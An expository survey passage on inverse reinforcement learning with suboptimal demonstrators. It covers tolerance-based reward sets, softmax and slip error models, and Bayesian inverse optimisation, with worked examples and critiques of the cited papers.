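In a navigation experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how close to optimal the robot expected the person to be. The robot did best at an intermediate setting. Their explanation is that when the robot expects near-perfect behaviour, many values of θ are consistent with the same path, so the person cannot show it which is right. The strict view therefore hinders inference even when the person departs from optimal behaviour deliberately and helpfully.

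*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) describes an alternative for noisy answers, in which the observer lowers the weight of a hypothesis that disagrees with an answer but never eliminates it. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the true reward and a rival start with even odds. The observer multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 0.9 if it agrees with the answer given and by 0.1 if it disagrees. One wrong answer that fits the rival makes the odds nine to one against the true reward. One right answer that does not fit the rival makes them even again, and another makes them nine to one in favour of the true reward. If the observer instead multiplies by zero for disagreement, the first wrong answer permanently eliminates the true reward.

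## Allowing the behaviour to be slightly suboptimal

An observer can also loosen the test so that small mistakes don't rule out the true reward. The loosened test rejects a candidate reward only if the demonstrator could have done better under it by more than a set amount, rather than by any amount. The observer has to choose that amount, but doesn't need a theory of how mistakes arise.

The suboptimality gap of a policy under a reward r is the best achievable value minus the value that the policy achieves. The observer picks a tolerance ε and keeps every reward with a gap no larger than that:

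R(ε) = {r : V*(r) − V(r) ≤ ε}.

Here V(r) is the value of the demonstrator's policy under r, and V*(r) is the value of the best policy under r. When ε = 0, R(ε) is the feasible reward set. The posterior is defined as before, with R(ε) replacing the feasible reward set.

The gap can differ between starting states. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use the largest gap over all states, while Lazzati et al. and Kim et al. average the gap over the states where the demonstrator starts.

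### How the set grows with the tolerance

The flat-hunter with a true angle of 50 degrees gave up about 0.18 by choosing A over D. At any angle t, the loss from this choice is 0.9 sin t − 0.8 cos t, and the loss from choosing C when A was available is 0.4 cos t − 0.6 sin t. A negative value means there was no loss. The table uses the same tolerance for both choices.

| Tolerance | Angles that pass (degrees) | Share of the prior |
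|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7 to 41.6 | 8.8% |
| 0.1 | 25.7 to 46.4 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 17.6 to 51.2 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 0 to 61.0 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0 to 90 | 100% |

A tolerance of 0.2 is enough to keep the true angle in the set, but it makes the set about four times as wide as under the strict test. At a tolerance of 0.9, the choices give no information about the angle. The size of the gap makes no difference within the set. For example, with a tolerance of 0.2, an angle of 50 degrees keeps the same relative probability as 38 degrees, at which both choices were correct.

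Unlike the strict test, a test with a tolerance depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose the cat that walked to the study and stayed there actually prefers the kitchen by a margin m = R1 − R2. It then forgoes m at every step after the first, for a total discounted loss of mγ/(1 − γ), or 9m when γ = 0.9. A tolerance of 0.9 therefore admits any reward that favours the kitchen by up to 0.1. If γ is 0.99, the loss is 99m, and the same tolerance admits a margin of only about 0.009. The observer therefore has to know the cat's discount factor, which cancelled out under the strict test.

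Any reward passes if we multiply it by a small enough number, since its gap shrinks in proportion. R(ε) is therefore not a cone, and the observer must fix the scale of the rewards for a tolerance to be meaningful. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf limit rewards to between 0 and 1 for their main theorem, Lazzati and colleagues use −1 to 1, and Kim and colleagues fix the sum of the entries. If the observer knows the full policy, the set is still convex under any of these restrictions, so an average of rewards that pass also passes.

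A tolerance limits the total loss, not the loss from any single action. Kim and colleagues show that the gap equals the sum of the losses from the demonstrator's actions, each measured against optimal play and weighted by how often the demonstrator takes that action. Without discounting, one mistake with a loss of 1 uses as much of the tolerance as ten mistakes with a loss of 0.1 each.

### Scoring each reward by its gap

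The observer can also record each reward's gap and choose a tolerance later. Lazzati and colleagues call this reward compatibility. In their example, a person could have had cake or soup but eats a muffin. Two candidate rewards both give 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. The first gives 0.99 to the muffin and the second gives it 0. Both fail the strict test, because cake would have been better, but the gaps are 0.01 and 1, so the first reward describes this person better. A third reward, which gives 0.99 to the muffin, 0 to the cake and 1 to the soup, also has a gap of 0.01. It gets the same score as the first because eating the muffin gives no information about how cake compares with soup.

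If the observer knows that a novice demonstrator's expected return falls short of the optimum by at least L and at most U, Lazzati and colleagues score a reward by how far the shortfall under that reward lies outside this range. A reward under which the novice's behaviour is optimal therefore gets a worse score than one under which the shortfall is between L and U.

Their main argument for scoring rewards is that it can take less data than finding the exact feasible set. Suppose there are S rooms, and the demonstrator starts in a random room and acts once. One action has the same unknown reward θ in every room, and the other has a reward of zero. If the demonstrator takes the first action everywhere, every θ of at least zero is feasible. If it takes the second action in just one room, both actions must be optimal, so θ has to be exactly zero. An observer who hasn't checked every room cannot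 tell which case holds, so finding the exact feasible set takes at least S observations. With θ = 1 and a thousand rooms, however, the gap is 0 in the first case and only 0.001 in the second.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that even with a tolerance, finding the exact set R(ε) takes at least S observations in the worst case, because a single room can still move the set's boundary. The number falls only if the observer accepts a small error in each reward's gap. For each reward, their algorithm estimates the demonstrator's average return from recorded trajectories and the best achievable return from a separate exploration of the environment, then compares the difference with a threshold. With high probability, it misclassifies only rewards whose gaps are close to the threshold. In environments where transitions and rewards are linear in d known features, the number of demonstrations it needs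 grows with d, not with the number of states.

The exploration is essential. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same one of two paths and nobody has tried the other. The gap is 1 if the other path leads to a prize worth 1, and 0 if it leads nowhere useful. Even with unlimited recordings of the demonstrator, we could not tell which is the case.

### Putting a prior on the tolerance

An observer who doesn't know the right tolerance can give it a probability distribution. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf propose this as an alternative to the softmax choice model, which they find "rather awkward and hard to justify". They call it a policy-optimality prior, and the method has four steps:

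1. Start with a prior over the policies that the demonstrator might be following, and update it on the observed actions. Rewards play no part in this step.
2. Choose a prior β over the tolerance, where β([0, ε]) is the probability that the demonstrator's policy loses at most ε. It is the same for every policy.
3. For each policy π and each tolerance ε, take a fixed measure λ over rewards, restrict it to the rewards under which π loses at most ε, and rescale it so that it adds up to one.
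4. Average the result over the tolerances and over the policies.

For any set B of rewards, this gives

P(B | data) = ∫ ∫ [λ(B ∩ R(ε,π)) / λ(R(ε,π))] dβ(ε) dξ(π | data),

where R(ε,π) is the set from step 3 and ξ(π | data) is the posterior over policies from step 1.

With a finite list of rewards, the integral over ε becomes a sum. The observer draws K policies from their posterior and builds a loss matrix of the policies' largest gaps, with a row for each policy and a column for each reward. As ε rises, the set of rewards that pass changes only when ε reaches one of these entries, so the distribution in step 3 is constant between neighbouring entries. The sum weights the distribution on each interval by the prior probability that the tolerance lies in that interval. For an exponential prior with rate c, the interval from ε₁ to ε₂ has probability exp(−cε₁) − exp(−cε₂), and the average tolerance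 is 1/c.

Here is the calculation for one policy that loses 0, 0.5 and 2 under three rewards, with c = 1 and equal λ for each reward.

| Tolerance | Prior probability | Reward with loss 0 | Reward with loss 0.5 | Reward with loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.39 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.47 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Above 2 | 0.14 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weighted average | | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

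Each tolerance divides the rewards sharply into those that pass and those that fail. Averaging over the tolerances replaces this division with graded probabilities, which are higher for rewards with smaller losses because they pass at more tolerances. Unlike the strict test, this gives every reward on the list a nonzero probability, so the observer never rules one out permanently.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's printed sum for this calculation (their equation 4.6) omits the factor 1/K that averages over the policies, so the probabilities add up to K. The integral that the sum approximates includes the factor. The sum also works only if a reward whose loss equals ε counts as passing, although they define the set with a strict inequality. Step 3 can divide by zero if a policy loses something under every reward on the list. For example, if the smallest loss is 0.3, no reward passes at a tolerance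 of 0.2. Adding a constant reward to the list prevents this, because no policy loses anything under it.

Using K sampled policies instead of the whole posterior introduces an error. For a finite list of rewards with values between 0 and 1, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove that the expected error in the estimated value function is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K).

With γ = 0.95, values can be as large as 20, and the bound is 6.1 for 100 sampled policies and 0.70 for 10,000. The bound covers only the sampling error, so a poor prior over policies or tolerances can still make the answer wrong however many policies the observer draws.

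The test environment was a chain of five states with γ = 0.95, and the demonstrator was a reinforcement-learning agent that explored by taking a random action 1% of the time. The experiment compared the policy-optimality method with an imitator, which copies the observed behaviour, and with a softmax method, which draws rewards and inverse temperatures from the prior and weights them by how well they predict the demonstration. When the demonstration was long enough for the imitator to do rather well, the policy-optimality method still did consistently better, while the softmax method improved only slowly as the number of samples grew.

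Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf attribute this to the sampling. Policies drawn from the posterior fit the data, whereas most rewards drawn from the prior do not, and more of those rewards are wasted as the demonstration gets longer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method uses its samples efficiently, although each takes longer to process. It is much weaker evidence that a tolerance describes the demonstrator better than a softmax model does.

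### Ten rewards and two policies

An earlier example showed that inferring a policy first and then a reward can give a different answer from restricting a single prior over rewards. A simpler case shows which assumption causes the difference.

Suppose the observer has ten candidate rewards. Nine make policy 1 the only optimal policy, and the tenth makes policy 2 the only optimal policy. The data fit both policies equally well, and the tolerance is zero. If the observer starts with equal probabilities for the policies, each policy keeps a probability of 1/2. The nine rewards split policy 1's probability and get 1/18 each, while the tenth gets all of policy 2's probability, which is 1/2. If the observer instead starts with equal probabilities for the rewards, each reward stays at 1/10 because the data favour none of them.

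The two observers disagree because they have different priors over policies. The first considers the two policies equally probable. The second must give policy 1 a probability of 9/10, because nine of the ten rewards lead to it. If the first observer also used 9/10 and 1/10, every reward would get 1/10 and the disagreement would disappear. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf specify the prior over policies separately from the measure λ, which only divides each policy's probability among the rewards that pass. So λ is not the observer's prior over rewards. Here λ weights all ten rewards equally, but the one reward that leads to policy 2 has a probability of 1/2 before the first observer sees any data.

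A positive tolerance narrows the difference between the two methods. Suppose the wrong policy loses the same amount under every reward, and the tolerance is smaller than this amount with probability w. The lone reward then gets probability w/2 + (1 − w)/10, which is 0.3 when w is 1/2. Collecting more data also narrows the difference, because the two methods agree once the data determine which policy the demonstrator follows.

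If the ten rewards are distinct motives that the observer considers equally common, 1/10 is the right answer, and the policy-first method exaggerates the probability of a rare motive. But if the nine rewards are shaped versions of a single preference, their number reflects only how the observer wrote the list, and 1/2 is more sensible. An observer who starts from rewards can also get 1/2 by giving the nine versions a combined prior of 1/2, but has to notice that they represent the same preference.

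### Adding worse demonstrators to an optimal one

A tolerance can also make imperfect behaviour informative. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) consider an observer who watches one optimal demonstrator and several worse ones, and knows an upper limit on how much each of the worse ones loses in any state. Their example is a racing team that can watch professionals, test drivers and new talents.

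An optimal demonstrator's behaviour doesn't limit how much worse the actions it avoids could be, beyond any limit on the size of the rewards. A suboptimal demonstrator that takes some of these actions does provide a limit, because its total discounted loss from any starting state cannot exceed its tolerance. Suppose a second cat stays in the kitchen, and the observer knows that it loses at most 0.9 compared with the first cat, which lives in the study. With γ = 0.9, the second cat loses 9(R2 − R1) by staying in the kitchen, so R2 exceeds R1 by at most 0.1. The first cat's behaviour already implies that R2 is at least R1, so the difference lies between 0 and 0.1.

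Poiani and colleagues note that a second demonstrator adds nothing if it behaves exactly like the optimal one, or if its tolerance is at least 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible gap when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The most useful addition is a demonstrator who acts very differently from the optimal one but still loses little reward. However, Poiani and colleagues also find that estimating the resulting smaller feasible set from samples is statistically harder than estimating the feasible set of a single optimal demonstrator.

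### Several demonstrators, none of them optimal

Kim and colleagues drop the assumption that demonstrators are optimal. The observer specifies how suboptimal each demonstrator may be, then intersects the sets of reward functions that explain each demonstrator's behaviour within that tolerance to get a joint set.

Knowing a limit on how many mistakes each person made can be enough to find the true reward, even if everyone made some. Suppose that three rooms have two doors each, with a prize behind one door in every room. Three people each choose the right door in two rooms and the wrong door in the third, and each goes wrong in a different room. The observer sees their choices and knows that nobody made more than one mistake, but doesn't know where the prizes are. Only the true arrangement of the prizes, out of eight possible ones, is consistent with this, because under any other at least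 one person would have made two or more mistakes.

To compute the joint set in an MDP, Kim and colleagues extend their linear-programming form. They scale each demonstrator's occupancy measure d so that it adds up to one. Together with their scale for rewards, this keeps every gap between 0 and 1. A reward r passes if there are numbers v(s) such that

v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] ≥ r(s,a) for every state and action, and

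(1 − γ) E[v(s₀)] − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k,

where s₀ is the starting state and r·dₖ is demonstrator k's scaled return. The first line ensures that v is at least the best achievable value. The second requires each demonstrator's return to be within its tolerance of that value. For an optimal demonstrator, the second line held with equality. The same v serves for everyone, since the best achievable value depends on the reward and not on who is acting. Each additional demonstrator therefore adds just one linear inequality.

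A new demonstrator shrinks the joint set exactly when its tolerance is smaller than its largest gap under any reward still in the set. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that guarantees shrinkage. If the earlier demonstrators visited n state-action pairs and the new one spends a share α of its discounted time on other pairs, a tolerance below α/n is enough. This condition is demanding, since with n = 50 and α = 0.2 the tolerance has to be below 0.004. They attribute this to their scale, on which the average reward per pair is also very small.

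They then ask how much the truly optimal policy could lose under a reward still in the set. If the most it could lose is zero, it is optimal under every remaining reward. Their first bound limits this loss to any demonstrator's tolerance plus the total absolute difference between that demonstrator's occupancy measure and the optimal one. If a demonstrator's occupancy differs by 0.06 in total and its tolerance is 0.02, the optimal policy loses at most 0.08 under any remaining reward. The bound also holds for a weighted average of demonstrators, with their tolerances averaged in the same way.

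The second bound does not need anyone to be nearly optimal. Take a wrong reward under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. Suppose there is also a reference reward, under which the optimal policy really is optimal, and a demonstrator whose gap under the reference is at most δ below its tolerance ε. Finally, suppose that switching from the reference to the wrong reward is no worse for the optimal policy's return than for the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's gap under the wrong reward is then the sum of three parts:

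- the optimal policy's own gap, which is more than δ;
- the difference between the effects of the switch on the two returns, which is at least zero;
- the demonstrator's gap under the reference reward, which is at least ε − δ.

The sum exceeds ε, so the demonstrator's constraint rules out the wrong reward. If the observer can find such a reference and demonstrator for every wrong reward of this kind, no remaining reward makes the optimal policy lose more than δ.

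This argument depends on nearly exact tolerances. In the prize example, allowing each person up to two mistakes would leave five of the eight arrangements possible.

### Comparison with methods that pool the data

Kim and colleagues compare their approach with two estimators that fit a single reward to all the data. One is a maximum-entropy estimator based on a softmax-type model, and the other learns from rankings. They prove that both estimators can have constant error in cases where the first bound for their own approach is arbitrarily small.

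The proof for the maximum-entropy estimator uses two actions. One good demonstrator nearly always takes the better action and has a small tolerance. Many bad demonstrators always take the worse action and have a tolerance of 1, which allows any reward, so they have no effect on the joint set. But the maximum-entropy estimator fits everyone's behaviour, so enough bad demonstrators outweigh the good one. With an inverse temperature of 5 for the good demonstrator and 1 for each bad one, thirteen bad ones make the estimated reward of the worse action at least 0.5 higher than that of the better one.

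The proof assumes that the observer fixes positive inverse temperatures in advance. An observer who knew that the bad demonstrators' choices were uninformative could set those demonstrators' inverse temperatures to zero, and the estimator would ignore them. So the proposition shows that a softmax-type model can fail when it gives bad demonstrators' choices too much weight, but not that every such model must fail.

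The ranking example has three actions. All the rankings are correct, but each one compares a demonstrator with the worst action. Two of the three rankings involve demonstrators who mostly take the second-best action, and the estimator assigns all the reward to that action. The joint set avoids this error because one demonstrator, who always takes the best action, has a declared tolerance of zero, which the ranking estimator isn't given.

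The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that transport the agent elsewhere. In one version, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, different from the others'. Every demonstrator had a tolerance of 0.1 and an inverse temperature of 1. The table shows the average loss of the optimal policy under the learnt reward, over 20 random maps.

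| Version | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Joint set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Joint set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is more interesting because the joint-set method still improves greatly even though no demonstrator is close to optimal. However, the methods differ in more than their tolerances. Constant rewards satisfy the constraints at any tolerance, so Kim and colleagues select the reward in the joint set that most favours the average demonstrator over a poor baseline policy, whereas the maximum-entropy method has no such baseline. The tolerance of 0.1 is also far too large for the simple shrinkage condition, which could hold only if the earlier demonstrators had visited fewer than ten state-action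 pairs.

In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer is a sequence of calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The model succeeded if it scored a correct answer higher than an answer with one wrong tool name. The joint-set method succeeded in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five, and averaged 70.2%. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

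The baseline probably explains much of the difference here. Its answers had "unknown" in place of every tool, which is exactly what the demonstrators wrote when they made a mistake. Favouring the demonstrators over this baseline therefore rewards their correct tool calls and penalises their mistakes. In most applications, an observer would not have a baseline that matches the demonstrators' errors so well.

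### Declaring too small a tolerance

All these methods with declared tolerances assume that the tolerance is at least as large as the demonstrator's real gap. If it is smaller, the observer excludes the true reward, as the strict test does. For the flat-hunter, a tolerance of 0.1 leaves only the angles from 25.7 to 46.4 degrees, which permanently excludes the true angle of 50.

Here too, the observer may not notice the error. Suppose the observer of the three rooms watches only the first person and wrongly believes that this person makes no mistakes. Exactly one arrangement of the prizes remains, and it is wrong. If the observer then watches the second person and allows two mistakes, the wrong arrangement remains possible. The set becomes empty, showing that something is wrong, only if the observer uses the correct limit of one mistake for the second person.

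Kim and colleagues suggest that observers who don't know the right tolerances start with generous values and lower them gradually, while checking how well the learnt reward performs on separate data and how badly it violates the constraints. Observers can use violations to detect that no reward satisfies all the constraints, but not that the tolerances have excluded the true reward while still allowing others. Keeping the tolerances generous is safer, but the set of allowed rewards may then be too large to be very useful. Kim and colleagues list the need to know the tolerances as a limitation of their framework and leave better ways of choosing them to future work.

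## Modelling the errors with a probability for each choice

A tolerance limits how much the demonstrator may lose, but it doesn't specify which mistakes are likely or how often they happen. An observer willing to make assumptions about this can assign a probability to every action under every reward. As long as none of these probabilities is zero, no observation can rule out a reward, and a reward that looks improbable after one mistake can become more probable with further evidence.

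### The softmax choice model

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed what has become the standard likelihood, the softmax choice model:

P(a|s,r) = exp(β Q\*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s,b)).

The sum runs over all the actions b available in s, and Q\* assumes optimal behaviour after the first action, as before. The inverse temperature β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and it makes fewer errors as β increases. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator's policy doesn't change over time, so the probabilities of separate observations multiply.

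A flat-hunter with β = 10 and a true angle of 50 degrees values A at 0.64 and D at 0.82, and so has a 15% probability of mistakenly choosing A over D. The same choice has a probability of 68% at 38 degrees, where A is the better flat, and about 1 in 8,000 at 90 degrees, where only quiet matters. Observing this choice therefore multiplies the odds of 38 degrees against 50 by 4.6. If the person then chose D over A twice, the odds of 50 against 38 would be multiplied by 7.2, and the true angle would again be the more probable of the two.

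The denominator of the formula depends on the reward, so the observer has to keep it. Ramachandran and Amir write the posterior as the prior times the exponential of β times the summed Q\* values, and put everything else into a constant. Taken literally, this favours rewards that are high everywhere. Suppose the cat walks from the kitchen to the study, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The walk has a Q\* of 10 if both rooms give a reward of 1, and a Q\* of 9 if only the study does. Leaving out the denominator therefore gives the first reward 2.7 times the weight of the second. When the denominator is included, the walk has a probability of 50% under the first reward and 71% under the second. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) write out the denominator for every observation.

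Ramachandran and Amir's sampling method, PolicyWalk, is a random walk like the one for the strict likelihood. Unlike that walk, it moves between neighbouring points on a grid of reward vectors and can pass through every reward that the prior allows. For each proposed reward, it improves the current policy only if that policy is no longer optimal. It then moves to the proposed reward with a probability equal to that reward's posterior density divided by the current reward's, or with certainty if this ratio is above one.

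For a uniform prior, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the number of steps the walk needs grows only with the square of the number of states N, provided that no reward is larger than about 1/N. They consider this limit harmless because scaling the rewards up afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but scaling changes the softmax probabilities. If the rewards shrink and β stays fixed, the modelled demonstrator becomes almost random, and raising β to compensate makes their bound on the number of steps grow exponentially with N. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that the walk will be fast when the demonstrator is reliable and the environment is large.

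Their experiments are more encouraging, partly because the demonstrators did not follow the softmax model. One was a learning agent stopped shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned a limited number of steps ahead. In random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method still estimated the reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policy had a lower loss.

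### The limit of an error-free demonstrator

Let L(b) be the loss from action b, meaning the highest Q\* in the state minus Q\*(s,b), and let n be the number of actions with no loss. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of β times the highest Q\* gives

P(a|s,r) = exp(−β L(a)) / (n + Σ exp(−β L(b))),

where the sum now covers only the actions that lose something. As β grows, every term in this sum goes to zero. The probability of each optimal action goes to 1/n, and that of every other action goes to zero, which is the strict likelihood with ties split equally. If three actions are worth 10, 10 and 9, for instance, the third has a probability of 33% at β = 0, 16% at β = 1 and 0.3% at β = 5, while the other two approach one half each.

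Jeon and colleagues use this limit to connect the two ways of interpreting human behaviour. When β is very large, only the options with the highest reward have a noticeable probability, so the observer can read a choice as the set of inequalities described earlier. They write every kind of feedback they survey both as inequalities and as a softmax. The inequalities show only which rewards are consistent with the choice. They leave out the factor 1/n, which penalises rewards that make many options equally good.

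As β goes to infinity, behaviour also stops depending on the scale of the rewards. At any finite β, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer can infer at most their product from behaviour. An observer who assumes a value for β can infer the scale of the rewards from how often the agent errs, which is impossible if the agent always acts optimally. The observer still can't detect potential-based shaping, because it leaves the losses unchanged.

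Jeon and colleagues justify using an exponential, rather than some other function that rises with value, by deriving it from a person who is satisfied with an option whose reward is, on average, within ε of the best. Of all the ways to choose that meet this condition, the softmax has the maximum entropy, so using it assumes the least about the choice beyond its average loss. A larger ε gives a smaller β, but the same ε gives different values of β in different situations. If two options differ in reward by 1, an average loss of 0.1 means choosing the worse one 10% of the time, so β is 2.2. If they differ by 2, the same average loss means choosing the worse one only 5% of the time, so β is 1.5. An observer who applies one β to every choice therefore assumes more than a constant average loss.

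### Slips that ignore the cost

The slip model makes errors equally likely whatever they cost. With m actions, one of which is optimal, and a slip rate η,

P(a|s,r) = 1 − η if a is optimal, and η/(m − 1) otherwise.

If several actions are optimal, the observer can divide 1 − η equally among them and η among the rest. Melo and Lopes's update for ties instead gives each optimal action the full 1 − η. Bajgar and colleagues mention a related family of models with "sparse behaviour noise", in which the demonstrator is rational apart from occasional deviations.

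The difference from softmax is clearest when some errors are trivial and others disastrous. The example below applies both models to someone walking along a cliff path.

| Action | Loss | Softmax, β = 2 | Slip rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the path | 0 | 55% | 90% |
| Step into a puddle | 0.1 | 45% | 5% |
| Step off the cliff | 5 | 0.0025% | 5% |

A walker who followed the slip model would soon fall. The softmax walker is safe but steps into puddles nearly half the time. A higher β would make the walker step into fewer puddles, but it would also make a fall almost impossible. Softmax suits errors that come from misjudging how good the options are, since close calls are then the hardest. The slip model suits errors unrelated to the stakes, such as pressing the wrong button or misreading a listing.

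If each state has a single optimal action, a reward's likelihood under the slip model depends only on how many observed actions it fails to explain. For k unexplained actions out of N, the likelihood is (1 − η)^(N−k) × (η/(m − 1))^k. With three available actions in each state and a slip rate of 10%, each unexplained action divides the likelihood by 18, however large or small the loss from that action. The slip model therefore keeps the consistency constraints, which don't depend on the reward's scale, but each violation lowers the likelihood by a fixed factor instead of ruling the reward out.

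### Errors in the decision and errors in the objective

Operations researchers study a closely related problem called inverse optimisation. They observe decisions, such as purchases or delivery routes, and estimate the objective that the decision-maker was optimising. Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, explain that decisions may look suboptimal because of measurement errors, real departures from optimal behaviour, or a wrong model of the decision problem. Their method, like most in the field, returns a single best estimate of the objective with no distribution around it.

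Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, calculate a full posterior. The decision-maker faces N separate problems and, in each, chooses a decision x from a convex feasible set to minimise a cost that is linear in an unknown vector of weights θ. The feasible set and the cost can depend on known circumstances u, such as which flats are on offer. Only the direction of θ affects the best decision, so they fix the length of θ at one. They consider two processes that could produce errors.

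Under decision-space error, the decision-maker finds the optimal decision x\*(u,θ), and the observer sees it with random noise added. For example, a delivery driver might take the best route while a faulty GPS device records positions slightly off it. The likelihood depends on the distance between the observed decision and the optimal one, and the observed decision may be infeasible. The slip model is a version of this for a short list of options. The observer usually sees the optimal action, but sometimes noise replaces it with another one at random.

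If the feasible set has flat sides, the optimal decision is usually at a corner, and many values of θ lead to the same corner and so have the same likelihood. With a uniform prior, the posterior is therefore piecewise constant, and the consistency constraints form the boundaries between the pieces. The strict likelihood has the same boundaries but takes only two values.

Under objective-space error, nature perturbs θ before the decision-maker chooses. The decision-maker then finds the exact optimum for the perturbed vector θ̃, and the observer sees this decision without noise. The likelihood of a decision y is the total probability of all the perturbed vectors that make it optimal:

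P(y|u,θ) = ∫ p(θ̃|θ) dθ̃, over all θ̃ with x\*(u,θ̃) = y.

Suppose the flat-hunter's angle on any given day is the true angle plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. They choose A over D exactly when that day's angle is below 41.6 degrees. The probability of this is 20% if the true angle is 50 degrees, 64% if it is 38 degrees, and about 1 in 16,000 if it is 80 degrees.

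The consistency constraint is as strict as before, but it applies to the day's angle instead of the true angle. A normal distribution gives every interval a positive probability, so any true angle could produce a day's angle that satisfies the constraint. Chan and colleagues use the von Mises–Fisher distribution, an equivalent of the normal distribution for directions, which has the same property. Because each decision has its own perturbed objective, the person can choose A over D on Monday and D over A on Tuesday, and both choices can be optimal on the day. The strict test would leave only the angle at which the two flats are equal. As the perturbations shrink, the likelihood goes to one for angles inside the feasible interval and to zero for angles outside it.

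Some decisions are still impossible under this model. If the person picks a flat with scores of 0.1 for size and 0.1 for quiet when C is available, no angle between 0 and 90 degrees explains the choice. Perturbing the angle helps only if it leaves that range, which would mean the person dislikes size or quiet. In Chan and colleagues' problems, no objective explains a decision from the interior of the feasible set, so an observer who sees one needs decision-space error or a similar model.

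Singh, Chopin and Whiteley (2012), in *Bayesian Learning of Noisy Markov Decision Processes*, had already used perturbed objectives in an MDP. In their model, the demonstrator adds a normally distributed random number to the value of each action and takes the action with the highest total. The likelihood of an action is the probability that its total is the highest. They suggest that the random numbers may represent errors in carrying out a good policy, or a real part of the reward that the demonstrator can see and the observer cannot. If the random numbers were drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution instead, the result would be exactly the softmax model, so apparent softmax errors can also be the optimal choices of someone whose tastes fluctuate.

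The effect of listing an option twice depends on what fluctuates. If someone values A and D equally and D is listed twice, the softmax model gives each listing its own error, so the probability of choosing A falls from a half to a third. If only the weights on size and quiet fluctuate, A remains the best flat on half of all days. An observer who uses softmax therefore has to consider which options count as different.

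### Sampling perturbed decisions and objectives

Chan and colleagues give a random-walk sampler for each error process. For decision-space error, the sampler starts with a θ from the prior, finds the optimal decision for each of the N problems, and adds up the log-likelihoods of the observed decisions. It then proposes a nearby θ, solves all N problems again, and accepts or rejects the proposal by comparing posterior densities, as PolicyWalk does. The observer discards the early part of the walk and can estimate the size of the noise in the same loop.

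For objective-space error, the sampler first does one small calculation per decision to find a perturbed vector θ̃ that makes the decision optimal. The random walk over θ then only evaluates how probable these N vectors are under each proposal, without solving another optimisation problem.

This is a shortcut when several perturbed vectors fit one decision. The exact likelihood adds up their probabilities, but the sampler picks one vector and treats it as if the observer had seen it. Any angle from 0 to 41.6 degrees fits the flat-hunter's choice of A over D. If the sampler picks the midpoint, 20.8 degrees, it favours a true angle of 20.8 degrees over one of 50 by 71 to 1, while the exact likelihood favours it by only 5 to 1.

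Chan and colleagues expect the effect to fade as the observer sees decisions in more varied circumstances, but whether it does seems to depend on how the sampler picks an angle from each interval. The observer cannot tell from later decisions where in its interval an earlier day's angle lay, and a sampler that always picked the lowest angle would underestimate the true one however much data it had.

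### Consistency and coverage

Chan and colleagues prove that, as the number of decisions grows, the posterior probability of any region around the true θ goes to one. They assume that:

- circumstances vary enough for every wrong θ to lead to a different optimal decision from the true one some of the time;
- different optimal decisions produce different distributions of observations;
- near the true θ, the optimal decision and the likelihood change continuously (there is also a technical bound);
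- the prior gives some probability to every region around the true θ.

The proof measures how much the observations under a wrong θ differ from those under the true one, averaged over the circumstances. The first two assumptions make this difference positive for every wrong θ. The other two ensure that the prior gives some probability to the values of θ almost indistinguishable from the true one. The result then follows from a general theorem by Schwartz (1965).

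The proof has a gap for objective-space error, because it assumes that the likelihood depends only on the optimal decision. Flat C is the best of flats A, B and C at both 38 and 50 degrees, but the fluctuating flat-hunter chooses it with a probability of 63% at 38 degrees and 68% at 50. This difference gives the observer extra information, so the conclusion may well still hold, but it would need another proof. The theorem also does not cover the shortcut, which targets a different posterior.

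The experiments tested whether the samplers' 95% credible regions, which contain 95% of the posterior probability, contain the true θ 95% of the time. The problems had 20 unknown weights and a feasible set with either flat sides or a smooth surface. Chan and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each of 40 combinations of problem, error process, noise level and number of decisions. The regions contained the true θ in 93% to 99% of simulations, about what chance variation around 95% would produce. This held even for the flat-sided problems with objective-space error, where the sampler uses the shortcut. The table shows the posterior's average spread around its mean direction, in degrees, at the lower of the two noise levels.

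| Feasible set | Error process | Spread, 50 decisions | Spread, 1,000 decisions | Running time, 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sides | Decision-space | 42.6 | 3.3 | 23 hours |
| Flat sides | Objective-space | 40.0 | 7.8 | 11 minutes |
| Smooth | Decision-space | 11.0 | 3.7 | 6.5 hours |
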